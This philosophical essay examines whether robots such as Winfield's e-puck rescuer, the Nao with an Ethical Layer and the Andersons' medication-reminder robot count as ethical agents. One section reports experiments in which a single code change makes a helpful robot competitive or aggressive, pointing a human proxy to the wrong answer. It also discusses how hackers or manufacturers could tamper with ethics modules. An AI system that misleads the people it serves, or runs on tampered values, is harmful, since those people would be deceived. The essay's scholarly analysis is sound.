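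The scores from the four-action example support this. The total danger to the proxies is 20 if both fall, 14 if the rescuer blocks one and the other falls, and 8 if it blocks both. Under a theory that adds up harm, the rescuer should therefore save at least one, and dithering is the worst option. The engine dithered because it rated only the next move, not the whole sequence of turns, and each turn towards a proxy rated well at the time.

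The robot's switching doesn't depend on anything ethical. The same program would have switched back and forth in the same way if the proxies had been two parcels about to slide off a conveyor belt. People see a dilemma with two lives at stake, but the robot was only comparing two nearly equal numbers.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, examined the publicity about the experiment and concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions. They hold that an ethical decision must be part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. The robot develops none, and would dither as badly in its hundredth run as in its first. This condition may be too strict for people, since a passer-by who dies saving a child has surely made an ethical decision, even though she will never learn from it. They could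 reply that she drew on expertise developed over her lifetime, whereas the robot has none to draw on.

### An ethical zombie

Winfield judged the robot "not very" ethical in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). It cannot choose how to behave, because it is hard-coded to minimise harm, and it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He called it an "ethical zombie". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences.

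Winfield nevertheless considers the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. He argues that it reasons about ethics because it simulates the consequences of its possible actions, evaluates them and applies rules to choose an action. This doesn't contradict his remark about choice, since Moor requires free will only of full ethical agents.

The magazine Elektor asked Winfield whether the robot could be ethical if it made no moral judgments of its own. He replied, "Being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical." He has a point, since a woman whose parents raised her to be honest is no less honest for that. But the robot might still fail to be ethical for another reason, such as not understanding what harm is.

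The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper defended the more limited claim that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered. She told Winfield that almost any plausible moral theory gives some weight to an action's consequences.

An explicit ethical agent has to represent ethical categories and compute with them, and it is doubtful that a danger score is an ethical category. A score of 10 stands for a physical event, such as falling into a hole. A mining company could use the same scores to decide which of its driverless trucks to save. The rescuer's program looks ethical because its rule puts the human's score before the robot's. This priority is only the order in which the program compares the numbers, and the program doesn't represent it as right or obligatory. In the published version of the rule, the word "ethical"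 appears only in a comment for human readers, which the computer ignores.

The rescue robot seems closer to what Moor called an implicit agent than to an explicit one. Moor classed cockpit warning devices as implicit agents, and they also detect danger to people and respond to it. The robot's consequence engine does much more, since it compares 30 actions and can take the robot off its own route, but comparing more actions does not make physical danger an ethical category. The robot also lacks the range Moor expected of explicit agents. It handles one kind of situation and often fails when there are two proxies.

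In June 2025, Winfield still described the experiment as, to the best of his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. He also said that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that any were unlikely to be for some years. He excluded robots that stop when someone walks in front of them, which he regards as implicit ethical agents.

### What a proof can cover

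Trials show only what happened in the runs someone carried out. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which software checks whether a given statement is true in every possible run of a program. To make this feasible, they rewrote the consequence engine and replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

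The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but could not confirm that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never believe that she has fallen in.

Even so, one of the humans never fell, while the other had about a 72 per cent chance of falling. This happened because the robot always moved first to the same far corner, the closest point to its goal that it could safely reach. We can therefore learn little about the e-pucks from the 72 per cent figure.

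The proof is about the robot's "beliefs", which are records in its program. These records match what happens in the grid, but with a faulty sensor, the proved statement could still be true even if a person had fallen into the hole.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if each alternative would do the same or would make the human fall or collide.

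No number of trials with e-pucks could establish this as firmly. But the proof covers only the step from predicted outcomes to the selection of an action, so it cannot show that the predictions are accurate or that the priorities are good. People have to decide beforehand which priorities are good. A manufacturer that ranked its robot above human beings could obtain an equally valid proof that the engine always protected the robot first.

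The researchers acknowledge that the engine has other limits. It evaluates one action at a time, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. It also cannot allow a slight harm to a person, such as a stubbed toe, to prevent the robot's destruction.

They conclude that their model "embodies the ethical principles we expect". If "embodies" has van de Poel and Kroes's meaning, the proof supports only part of this claim. It shows that the designers' priorities determine which action the engine selects, but whether anyone is safer also depends on the sensors and the simulator. The proof is no evidence that the robot judges anything. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class guaranteed behaviour as implicit, so on their definition the proof counts against calling the engine an explicit ethical agent. Winfield, who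 helped to produce the proof, claims a higher class for the robot than their definition gives this version of his engine.

### Values as items on a list

Winfield called his robot a zombie because it cannot choose or justify what it does. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses a similar name for beings that act like people but feel nothing. She argues that algorithms are like these beings and cannot be moral agents, because moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. On her view, any explicit ethical agent must also be a full one, because identifying ethical problems and responding adequately to them requires feeling.

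Véliz argues that a moral agent acts for moral reasons, that a reason is something that matters to the agent, and that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot is carrying out an instruction. The strain on the person's arms is not a reason for it to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values can at most be "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each. The four-action table fits this description closely.

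She adds that a machine without understanding can pursue only a proxy for what matters. For example, a programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. Winfield's robot has the same weakness. If a repairer needed to climb into the hole to mend a pipe, the robot would block her. The programmer could add an exception for repairers, but would then need another for firefighters.

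Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the best reply to Véliz. She argues that an entity with no experiences could still have the capacities that moral agency requires, including moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons. People have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when somebody else is hurt. An entity that had never felt pain could know that people want pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects people's behaviour. Semler thinks this would be enough for the entity to know its obligations.

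Semler also describes moral understanding as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these seems to require feelings. People often have feelings when they respond to reasons, but she warns against concluding that they must.

Véliz could answer that such an entity would know a lot about pain without caring about it. She relies on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that feelings are also needed. However, Semler points out that philosophers who follow Hume today commonly define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. If they are right, an entity could want to relieve someone's pain without feeling anything. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether caring is a feeling or a state defined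 by its role in producing action.

If Semler is right, a lack of sentience does not by itself rule out moral agency. But her argument gives little reason to call Winfield's robot a moral agent, because the robot has none of the abilities she lists. It has no concept of pain, cannot explain why falling is bad and cannot apply what it does in the arena to a different kind of danger.

Véliz also warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a robot ethical, particularly if it fails to save someone. But it doesn't show what the robot can or cannot do, since calling the robot ethical could be accurate even if it helped the manufacturer avoid blame.

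### The argument from biology

Another objection draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's argument that morality grew out of the brain chemistry that attaches mammals to their young. A mammal avoids pain and looks after itself, and it feels a similar distress when its offspring are in danger. In humans, this concern extends to friends and neighbours, and the pain of other people's disapproval helps them learn social rules. A robot has no living body to look after, so it has no concern for itself that could extend to anyone else.

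Winfield and colleagues write that the robot in their rescue experiments can compromise its own safety to protect another. A person who does this gives up something that matters to her. The robot has a number that rises near a hole and affects where it goes, but falling in would not make the robot worse off.

Semler's warning about the common case applies here too. Churchland's account may explain how humans came to care about one another, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to become a moral agent. Defenders of the biological argument would have to show that morality requires attachment, not just that mammals acquired morality through it. Anyone who rejects the argument still has to describe another way, and the consequence engine doesn't provide one, because its designers supplied the concern for others as a rule about which number to compare first.

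## A helper turned rival by a small code change

If a robot protects people only because of a rule about which number to compare first, anyone who can edit the program can change the rule. Winfield and the roboticist Dieter Vanderelst tried this with the Ethical Layer, their successor to the consequence engine. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes the Ethical Layer.

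### The Ethical Layer

Most robot controllers fit a three-level model. The top level sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following a corridor and opening a door, and the bottom level turns the tasks into movements. The Ethical Layer is a separate part added alongside these levels. The ordinary controller sends it a set of possible next actions, and the layer simulates each one, as the consequence engine does. An evaluation module scores the outcomes, and the layer uses the scores to select or block actions.

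Vanderelst and Winfield think that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental processes they use for other decisions. They kept the robot's ethical layer separate for engineering reasons. A separate layer can act as a fail-safe, and engineers can inspect it without examining the rest of the controller.

The researchers tested the Ethical Layer with two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. A blue Nao had the Ethical Layer, and a red one acted as a proxy for a human. The arena contained two tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. About once a second, the blue robot inferred from the proxy's gaze which table it was heading for. It then simulated walking to either table or to one of three points on the proxy's path. Both robots stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other, so the blue robot could halt the proxy by getting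 in its way.

The evaluation module ranked the outcomes by Asimov's laws. If an option would leave the proxy in danger, its score depended only on how great the danger was. Otherwise, its score depended on whether the option carried out any order from the proxy and on the blue robot's own safety. The researchers used the same code in all four experiments.

| Situation | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|
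| It was heading for the dangerous table, and the proxy stood still | Went to the safe table instead |
| The proxy ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The proxy walked towards the dangerous table | Blocked the proxy, then continued to its own goal |
| The same, but the proxy had ordered it to the safe table | Blocked the proxy first, then obeyed |

In the third experiment, the blue robot went closer to the danger than the proxy did. The second result reflects less well on the robot, because nobody gained anything from sending it to the dangerous table, and a person would probably have asked what the order was for.

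The layer overrode the controller only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevented needless switching. This margin might not have helped the rescuer that dithered between two proxies, because the layer would have enforced neither rescue if both scored about the same.

### Three robots from one program

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used the layer in a different setting. They imagine a woman playing a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and points to the correct cup. In the laboratory version, two marked places on the floor served as response buttons. Only the blue Nao, not the proxy, knew which button was correct. It could do nothing, or walk or point to either button. Its simulation assumed that the proxy would always go where the blue robot pointed.

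The program gave each robot a score that rose with its final distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre or more away scored almost 1. The researchers changed the single line of code that set how the two robots' scores determined an option's value, and ran each version several times.

| Version | What made an option good | When the proxy headed for the correct button | When the proxy headed for the wrong button |
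|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | A high score for the proxy | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct button |
| Competitive | A high score for itself | Took the correct button and blocked the proxy | Took the correct button |
| Aggressive | A low score for the proxy | Pointed to the wrong button | Did nothing |

The proxy followed the aggressive robot's advice and lost. That robot never went to the correct button itself, because its own score didn't count. The helpful and aggressive robots each stood still in half of the situations, and an observer who saw only the runs in which they stood still could not have told them apart.

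Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone require the same ability to predict what will happen to her. Because the Nao has this ability, reversing its scores makes it work out how to make someone lose, which is more serious than the factory arm moving at the wrong time when its wires are crossed.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield describes the few lines of code that contain a robot's ethical rules as a single point of vulnerability. Keeping the rules in a separate layer makes them easy to inspect but also easy to replace. A manufacturer could alter them for profit, a user could choose bad settings, or a hacker could change them across a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

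Vanderelst and Winfield became more worried about this over time. In an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. By 2018 they seriously doubted that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he had changed his mind in the previous two years. The experiments were the same in both versions of the paper, so the change reflects a different estimate of the risk from people who might tamper with the robots.

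One line of the program determined whose outcome counted and whether the robot tried to improve or worsen it. Another part, which all three versions used, defined a good outcome as ending up far from the wrong button. The aggressive robot could make the proxy lose only because the program represented losing correctly. The experiments therefore do not show that the robot's whole value system was in one line.

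Nor do they show that the helpful robot embodied no value. Its designers built it to help the proxy, and it did. By changing the line of code, they redesigned it for another purpose. Van de Poel would not say that the robot had disembodied the value, because the robot did not change itself.

### Whose value was it?

It is tempting to draw a stronger conclusion about who the value belonged to:

1. The programmer decided that the robot would help the proxy, and could reverse this by changing one line.
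2. Nothing in the robot contributed to the decision or would have resisted the reversal.
3. Therefore, the value belonged to the programmer and not to the robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield come close to this when they write that robots are simply tools and that responsibility for their behaviour must always lie with human beings. But responsibility can exist without ownership. Parents, for example, may be responsible for what a small child does, although the child's wishes are her own.

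The first premise gives the conclusion little support. Other people can change a person's values too, through upbringing, propaganda or drugs. A stroke can make a kind man cruel, but this doesn't show that his earlier kindness belonged to somebody else. The size of the change matters even less. A small change that reverses a value shows where the value is stored, but it doesn't show that the value was absent. Deleting the word "not" from a patient's instruction not to resuscitate her reverses its meaning, but the original instruction was still hers.

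The second premise matters more. If someone secretly made a nurse indifferent to her patients, her memories, friendships and other commitments would conflict with the change. She might notice that something was wrong, or a colleague might persuade her. No other part of the Nao's program depends on the value of helping, so nothing conflicts with the new line of code. This is a good reason to deny that the robot had the value in the way a person does.

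Engineers could make the value harder to remove by spreading it across thousands of trained connections. That would not be enough to make it the robot's own. A tattoo forced on someone is also hard to remove, but it doesn't express her taste.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a much more sophisticated robot might not be responsible for its actions, because its values and capacities came from engineers. They note that when philosophers say robots lack some capacity required for moral agency, roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values.

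Hakli and Mäkelä rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on a person's history. Suppose a philosopher works twelve hours a day because of values she developed herself, and someone secretly manipulates her colleague's mind to give him the same values. The two are "psychological twins", but on Mele's view only she is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think an engineered robot may resemble the manipulated colleague.

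The example shows that "his own values" can mean values he holds or values he acquired authentically. The manipulated colleague has values in the first sense, since he thinks about them and plans his life around them, but he didn't acquire them authentically. The Nao has values in neither sense, so its history makes little difference. History would matter only for a robot that already had values in the first sense.

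Even then, the fact that a robot's values were imposed need not settle the question. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, questions his aims and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot. But they have granted that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported, so it seems able to do what the son did. They could reply that engineers also designed the standards it would use for reflection. The son did not choose his first standards either, although nobody could set them as precisely as an engineer might set a robot's.

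### Values that grow from a body

If the problem is that someone wrote the value into the robot, one solution is to let the robot acquire it. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) reject rules that people impose on robots, including Asimov's, and propose that a robot's morality should grow out of its own body and experience. They describe seven abilities such a robot would need, but have not built one.

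The first is a simulated physiology, with internal variables that the robot must keep within limits and artificial hormones that affect its behaviour. This would give the robot a basis for treating some things as good or bad for itself. It would then develop among people, somewhat as a child does. It would also need social emotions and the ability to learn by watching others, perceive cause and effect, remember what actions lead to, and infer what others are trying to do.

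They give an example of how these would work together. The robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. It recognises the cry as a negative reaction and traces it to the blow. It then lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as it would if it had hit someone itself. It may also come to expect more violence from the attacker, and reproach him or step in.

The robot's emotions would depend on the difference between what happened and what it expected. For example, if it expected praise with a value of 0.8 and received only 0.3, its emotional state would be 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, a kind of disappointment. Balkenius and colleagues similarly define shame as the expectation of punishment from others, such as scorn. They claim that such robots would be "true moral agents" within the limits of the robots' experience.

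This improves on the Nao in one respect. Many habits, memories and expectations would depend on the robot's aversion to hitting, so nobody could cleanly reverse it with one line of code after the robot had developed. But engineers would still decide at the start that another person's cry counts as negative. With a small change at that stage, they could make it count as positive, and the same learning process would teach the robot to hit people.

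*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) provides some evidence that bodily regulation does not produce concern for others by itself. The researchers trained simulated agents to keep their own energy near a set level. As in Sanyal's experiment, an agent that could only observe a hungry partner's energy did not learn to feed that partner. Agents learned to help when the researchers added half of the partner's deviation from its set level to the agent's own deviation.

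In a further test, the agent could see only the partner's outward expressions. It learned to interpret them from how its own expressions matched its own energy. When the partner's inferred need affected the agent's own drive, the pair survived for about 2,100 time steps on average, compared with about 350 when the agent only observed the need. The agent learned to recognize need, but the researchers decided that the partner's need would matter to it. If they had changed the weight on that need from one half to a negative number, the agent would have benefited from its partner's hunger.

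Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that no one may need to add such a weight. A vulnerable agent that must survive for a long time in an unpredictable world benefits from keeping many options open. Other agents can expand those options, so keeping those agents healthy is often a good strategy.

One of Yoshida and Man's simulations seems to count against this. Either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it, so each had a reason to keep the other alive. They still did not learn to help without the added weight. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted a reward 500 steps away to less than one per cent of its full value. Christov-Moore and colleagues have much longer horizons in mind, so their proposal remains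 untested.

An agent that helps others because they are useful also has a moral weakness. It resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because honesty is good for business. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a possible use, but a dying patient can do little to expand a robot's options. They suggest a second route to helpful behavior, in which an agent comes to treat others who reliably coordinate with it as part of itself. This might lead a robot to help a patient it had known for years, but it is less clear why the robot would help a stranger.

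### Formative years

Even if a robot's values were its own, they might not be good. Balkenius and colleagues accept that a robot's morality would depend on where it "spends its formative years". They cite a 1961 experiment in which young children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that grew up among people who cheered bullies might learn to expect praise for hitting.

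Balkenius and colleagues say that a robot would still be moral in the sense of acting consistently with its own emotional and causal appraisals. They distinguish this from doing what is ultimately right, which philosophers still dispute. But a robot that consistently bullied people would also meet their standard, and it would be much less safe to be around than the helpful Nao, which had no values of its own.

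A robot that learned mainly from visible reactions would also miss wrongs that nobody reacts to, such as a theft that the victim never discovers. Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with symbolic offences. Their robot would struggle to learn why a community objects to a flag flying upside down, partly because it has no language, so nobody could explain the objection to it.

The robot's lack of language also limits its ability to correct a bad upbringing. The soldier's son began to change when killing made him uncomfortable, and a robot that registered its victims' cries might reach that point. But the son then asked himself whether his father's values were right. Balkenius and colleagues hope that a later robot with language could reason about the norms it had learned, but their outline does not explain how it would come to reject one.

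## A care robot with a principle learned from ethicists

The robot that Balkenius and colleagues outlined would learn its morals from whoever was around it. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that ordinary people have "a pretty bad record" and that robots should learn from ethicists instead. She and her husband, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, gave a Nao robot a principle derived from ethicists' verdicts, which the robot used to decide when to remind patients to take their medicine.

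In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe how the Nao can walk up to a patient, bring her medicine and talk to her. If she refuses the medicine, the robot can email an overseer, typically a doctor. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen's first ethical program, Jeremy, added up pleasure and displeasure, as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism requires. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they turned from that theory, which could permit killing one person to save five, to the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each duty binds unless a stronger one overrides it. He gave no procedure beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and the researchers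 wanted a machine to learn one.

### Scoring a refusal

The researchers began with a dilemma from medical ethics. A patient has refused a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy.

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe, preventable harm. For autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous decision is based on a sufficient understanding of the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such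 as pain or irrational fear.

In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and +2 for autonomy. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2, +2 and −1. The verdict was that the worker should accept the refusal, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous and concerns their own body.

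### From four verdicts to a principle

The program learned from four such cases using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program starts with the most general rule, that every action is preferable to every other. This rule is wrong because it also covers each example with the two actions swapped. The program then adds conditions until the rules cover all the correct verdicts and none of the swapped ones.

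The conditions are lower limits on the difference between the two actions' scores. For each case, the table shows the preferred action's score minus the other's, and the clause the program produced to cover it.

| Refusal | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 | Autonomy at least 3 |
| Drug to relieve a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 | Harm at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1 |
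| Chemotherapy, by a patient who denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 | Harm at least 1, autonomy at least −2 |
| Surgery on a facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 | Benefit at least 3, autonomy at least −2 |

One action is preferable to another if any of the four clauses is true. Anderson and colleagues write that, under this principle, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

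No weighted sum of the duties could fit these verdicts. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points each of harm and benefit outweigh 2 points of autonomy. In a weighted sum, 4 points of each would then outweigh 4 points of autonomy, and therefore also 3. But in the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy outweigh 4 points each of harm and benefit. The clauses can fit both cases because they make a fully autonomous refusal final.

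The achievement is modest because the dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a refusal that is or isn't fully autonomous. The program learned from four and got the other 14 right. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, said that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated the principle before, and took this as evidence that machines could help ethicists discover principles. But a person who wrote out the 18 verdicts could probably have found the same rule in an afternoon.

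### One refused dose

The robot faces a similar dilemma, except that it must decide whether to notify the overseer rather than whether to try again. The overseer first enters the time the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good that taking it could do, and how long each effect would take. As time passes, the program raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers those for not reminding her. Once she has disregarded a reminder, it does the same for notifying the overseer.

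Suppose a patient refuses a heart tablet at 10 a.m. The doctor has entered that missing it would cause considerable harm (a score of 2) after eight hours, and that taking it has no benefit beyond preventing that harm. Suppose also that the harm score changes by one point every four hours, that the score for notifying starts at zero when she refuses a second time, and that her refusal is not fully autonomous. The differences are then as follows.

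| Time | Options | Harm | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Remind again or accept | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Accept for now |
| 2 p.m. | Remind again or accept | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Remind again |
| 2 p.m., after she refuses again | Notify or accept | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Accept for now |
| 6 p.m. | Notify or accept | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Notify |

The third clause makes the robot remind her at 2 p.m. and send the email at 6 p.m. If the tablet were a vitamin with a small benefit, worth 1 point, the difference in benefit would never exceed 2. The fourth clause requires 3, so the robot would leave her alone.

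If her refusal were fully autonomous, accepting it would score +2 for autonomy. The difference would be −3, and the robot would neither remind her nor notify anyone, however great the harm. But the overseer enters nothing about the patient's reasons. *Robot Be Good* states the robot's principle without the condition about autonomy, so the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The robot would therefore give the patient with religious objections more reminders and eventually email his doctor, although the verdict in the first training case was to accept his decision. The Andersons could reply that an email doesn't force anything on him and that the doctor can ask about his reasons. Even so, the robot's principle omits the distinction that decided the first training case.

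The original clauses also go wrong outside the 18 cases. Suppose a robot can remind a patient by speaking or by showing a picture. Both affect her autonomy equally, but speaking prevents slightly more harm, a difference of 1. The second clause then makes each option preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues say that a good ethical theory must not contradict itself, so they would presumably add this case to the training set and let the program refine the clause, whereas someone who grasped why harm matters would not need the extra example.

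### A justification or a printout

A pill dispenser that beeped three times and then alerted a nurse would do the same for a vitamin as for a heart tablet, whereas the Nao's single principle distinguishes between them. A principle stored explicitly can also serve as an explanation. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how GenEth, the Andersons' later program for deriving principles, explains a choice by reporting how two options compared on each ethical feature and citing the principle that decided between them. Anyone who objects can then dispute a particular score, a clause of the principle or a verdict used in training.

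In *Machine Ethics*, the Andersons argue that a machine can justify a correct action by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. They accept that moral responsibility requires intentionality and free will, but argue that justification does not. They also invoke Kant's idea of acting from duty, but Kant's shopkeeper could cite a principle of fair pricing to every customer and still care only about his profits.

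Moor's comparison between ethics and chess gives the Andersons better support. A chess program that sacrifices a knight to win a rook three moves later can display the moves it calculated. That calculation caused the sacrifice, and it is also a good justification, because anyone can play through the moves and see that they work, whether or not the program understands chess. Similarly, anyone can check that reminding the patient follows from the scores and the principle.

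But the rules of chess fix the aim of the game, so it needs no justification. A patient, however, may ask why preventing harm should count for more than her wish to be left alone. The robot's program contains no answer beyond the four verdicts it learned from. If the researchers had reversed all four, it would have learned the opposite principle and cited that instead.

A new nurse, too, may be unable to defend a hospital policy she cites, and the policy may still justify what she does. But if the patient said the tablet made her too dizzy to reach the toilet, the nurse would see that this matters, even if the policy didn't mention it. The robot would have to wait for someone to change a score. Its citation is like the warning on a medicine bottle not to drive, which gives the reader a good reason even though the bottle can't reason.

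This may explain why authors read Moor differently. Dennis and Fisher say that his explicit ethical agents should be able to justify their choices, while *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) mentions justification only for full ethical agents. The Andersons' robot can give a justification in the sense that the medicine bottle can, but it cannot defend one against an objection.

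*Ethics for Machines* argues by analogy with chess that the moral agent behind a program is its programmer. When a person plays chess well, the intelligent part was learning to play, and in existing chess programs humans did that part. The Andersons' program is a partial exception because it derived its rule from examples. Still, Anderson, Anderson and Anderson argue in *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent* that people should hold the designers, not the robots, responsible for what such robots do.

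### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which he published in 1980, challenges the idea that running any program could be enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in characters. He compares the shapes with those in the book, follows the rules and passes other characters out. Unknown to him, the slips contain questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than the man does, since it also just handles symbols according to their shape. He later set out the argument in steps:

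1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they specify how to manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room supports the third premise. Suppose the man in it applies the Andersons' principle. He receives cards with three numbers on them and presses a green button if the first number is at least 1 and the third is at least −2. He could do this for years without suspecting that the first number had anything to do with harm, or that the button sent an email about a sick woman. The first number is about harm only in the derived sense, because the Andersons and the doctor use it that way.

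The *systems reply* holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the characters and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, yet he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question. If the memorised program did amount to a second mind, the man might know nothing about what it understood, so his sincere denial wouldn't show that the system didn't understand Chinese.

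Even if the systems reply is right that a system running the right program could understand Chinese, it gives little reason to think that the Andersons' robot understands harm. The reply is plausible in Searle's example because a program that could answer any question in Chinese would have to connect each word with thousands of others. It could answer a question about a burnt hand by mentioning pain, bandages and hot stoves. The robot's principle connects "harm" with only two other numbers and four clauses.

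### Cameras, motors and harm

According to the *robot reply*, the man's symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. A computer inside a robot that could see, walk and handle things would be different, on this view, because real hamburgers would trigger its symbol for "hamburger". Searle replied that the sensors would only send more symbols into the room. The man could sit inside the robot's head, receiving numbers from a camera and sending out numbers that moved the legs, without knowing what the camera showed or where the robot was going.

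Searle also noticed that the reply supports part of his view, since it implies that a program needs more than symbols. But the reply may still be right. Some philosophers think that a mental symbol is about dogs partly because dogs reliably cause it. If so, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the symbols lack meaning, because their meaning would come from a connection he cannot see from inside the room.

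The Nao's camera helps it find the patient, so on such a theory its symbol for her location might be about where she is. But its harm score comes from a number that a doctor entered and the time that has passed. If the patient collapsed after missing her tablet, the collapse would not change the score. Dennis and Fisher found that this is common. The systems they surveyed either interpreted their surroundings in very simple ways or relied on an "oracle" to supply the information in a suitable form. So even if the robot reply succeeds, the Nao's sensors and motors don't connect the harm score, the symbol its ethics most depends on, to the patient's actual condition.

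Engineers could add better sensors. Dennis and Fisher describe a later version of Arkin's governor that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so the caregiver misses signs of emotion, which harms their relationship. The program responds to cues such as raised voices, and may then speak or gesture to the pair. Its symbol for a raised voice is connected to raised voices, but a raised voice matters here because someone may be hurt or humiliated. The program would need more than a microphone to connect a symbol to hurt or humiliation, and still more to understand why they are bad.

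### Where the ethics comes from

Anderson and colleagues took the robot's duties from Ross and the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Beauchamp and Childress also list justice, but the researchers left it out because their dilemma did not involve it. The researchers based the verdicts on the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the judgment of the project's own ethicist, whose views they said reflected a general consensus. They checked the learned principle against judgments from the same sources, so the 14 correct answers show that these judgments follow a simple rule but do not show that the rule is right.

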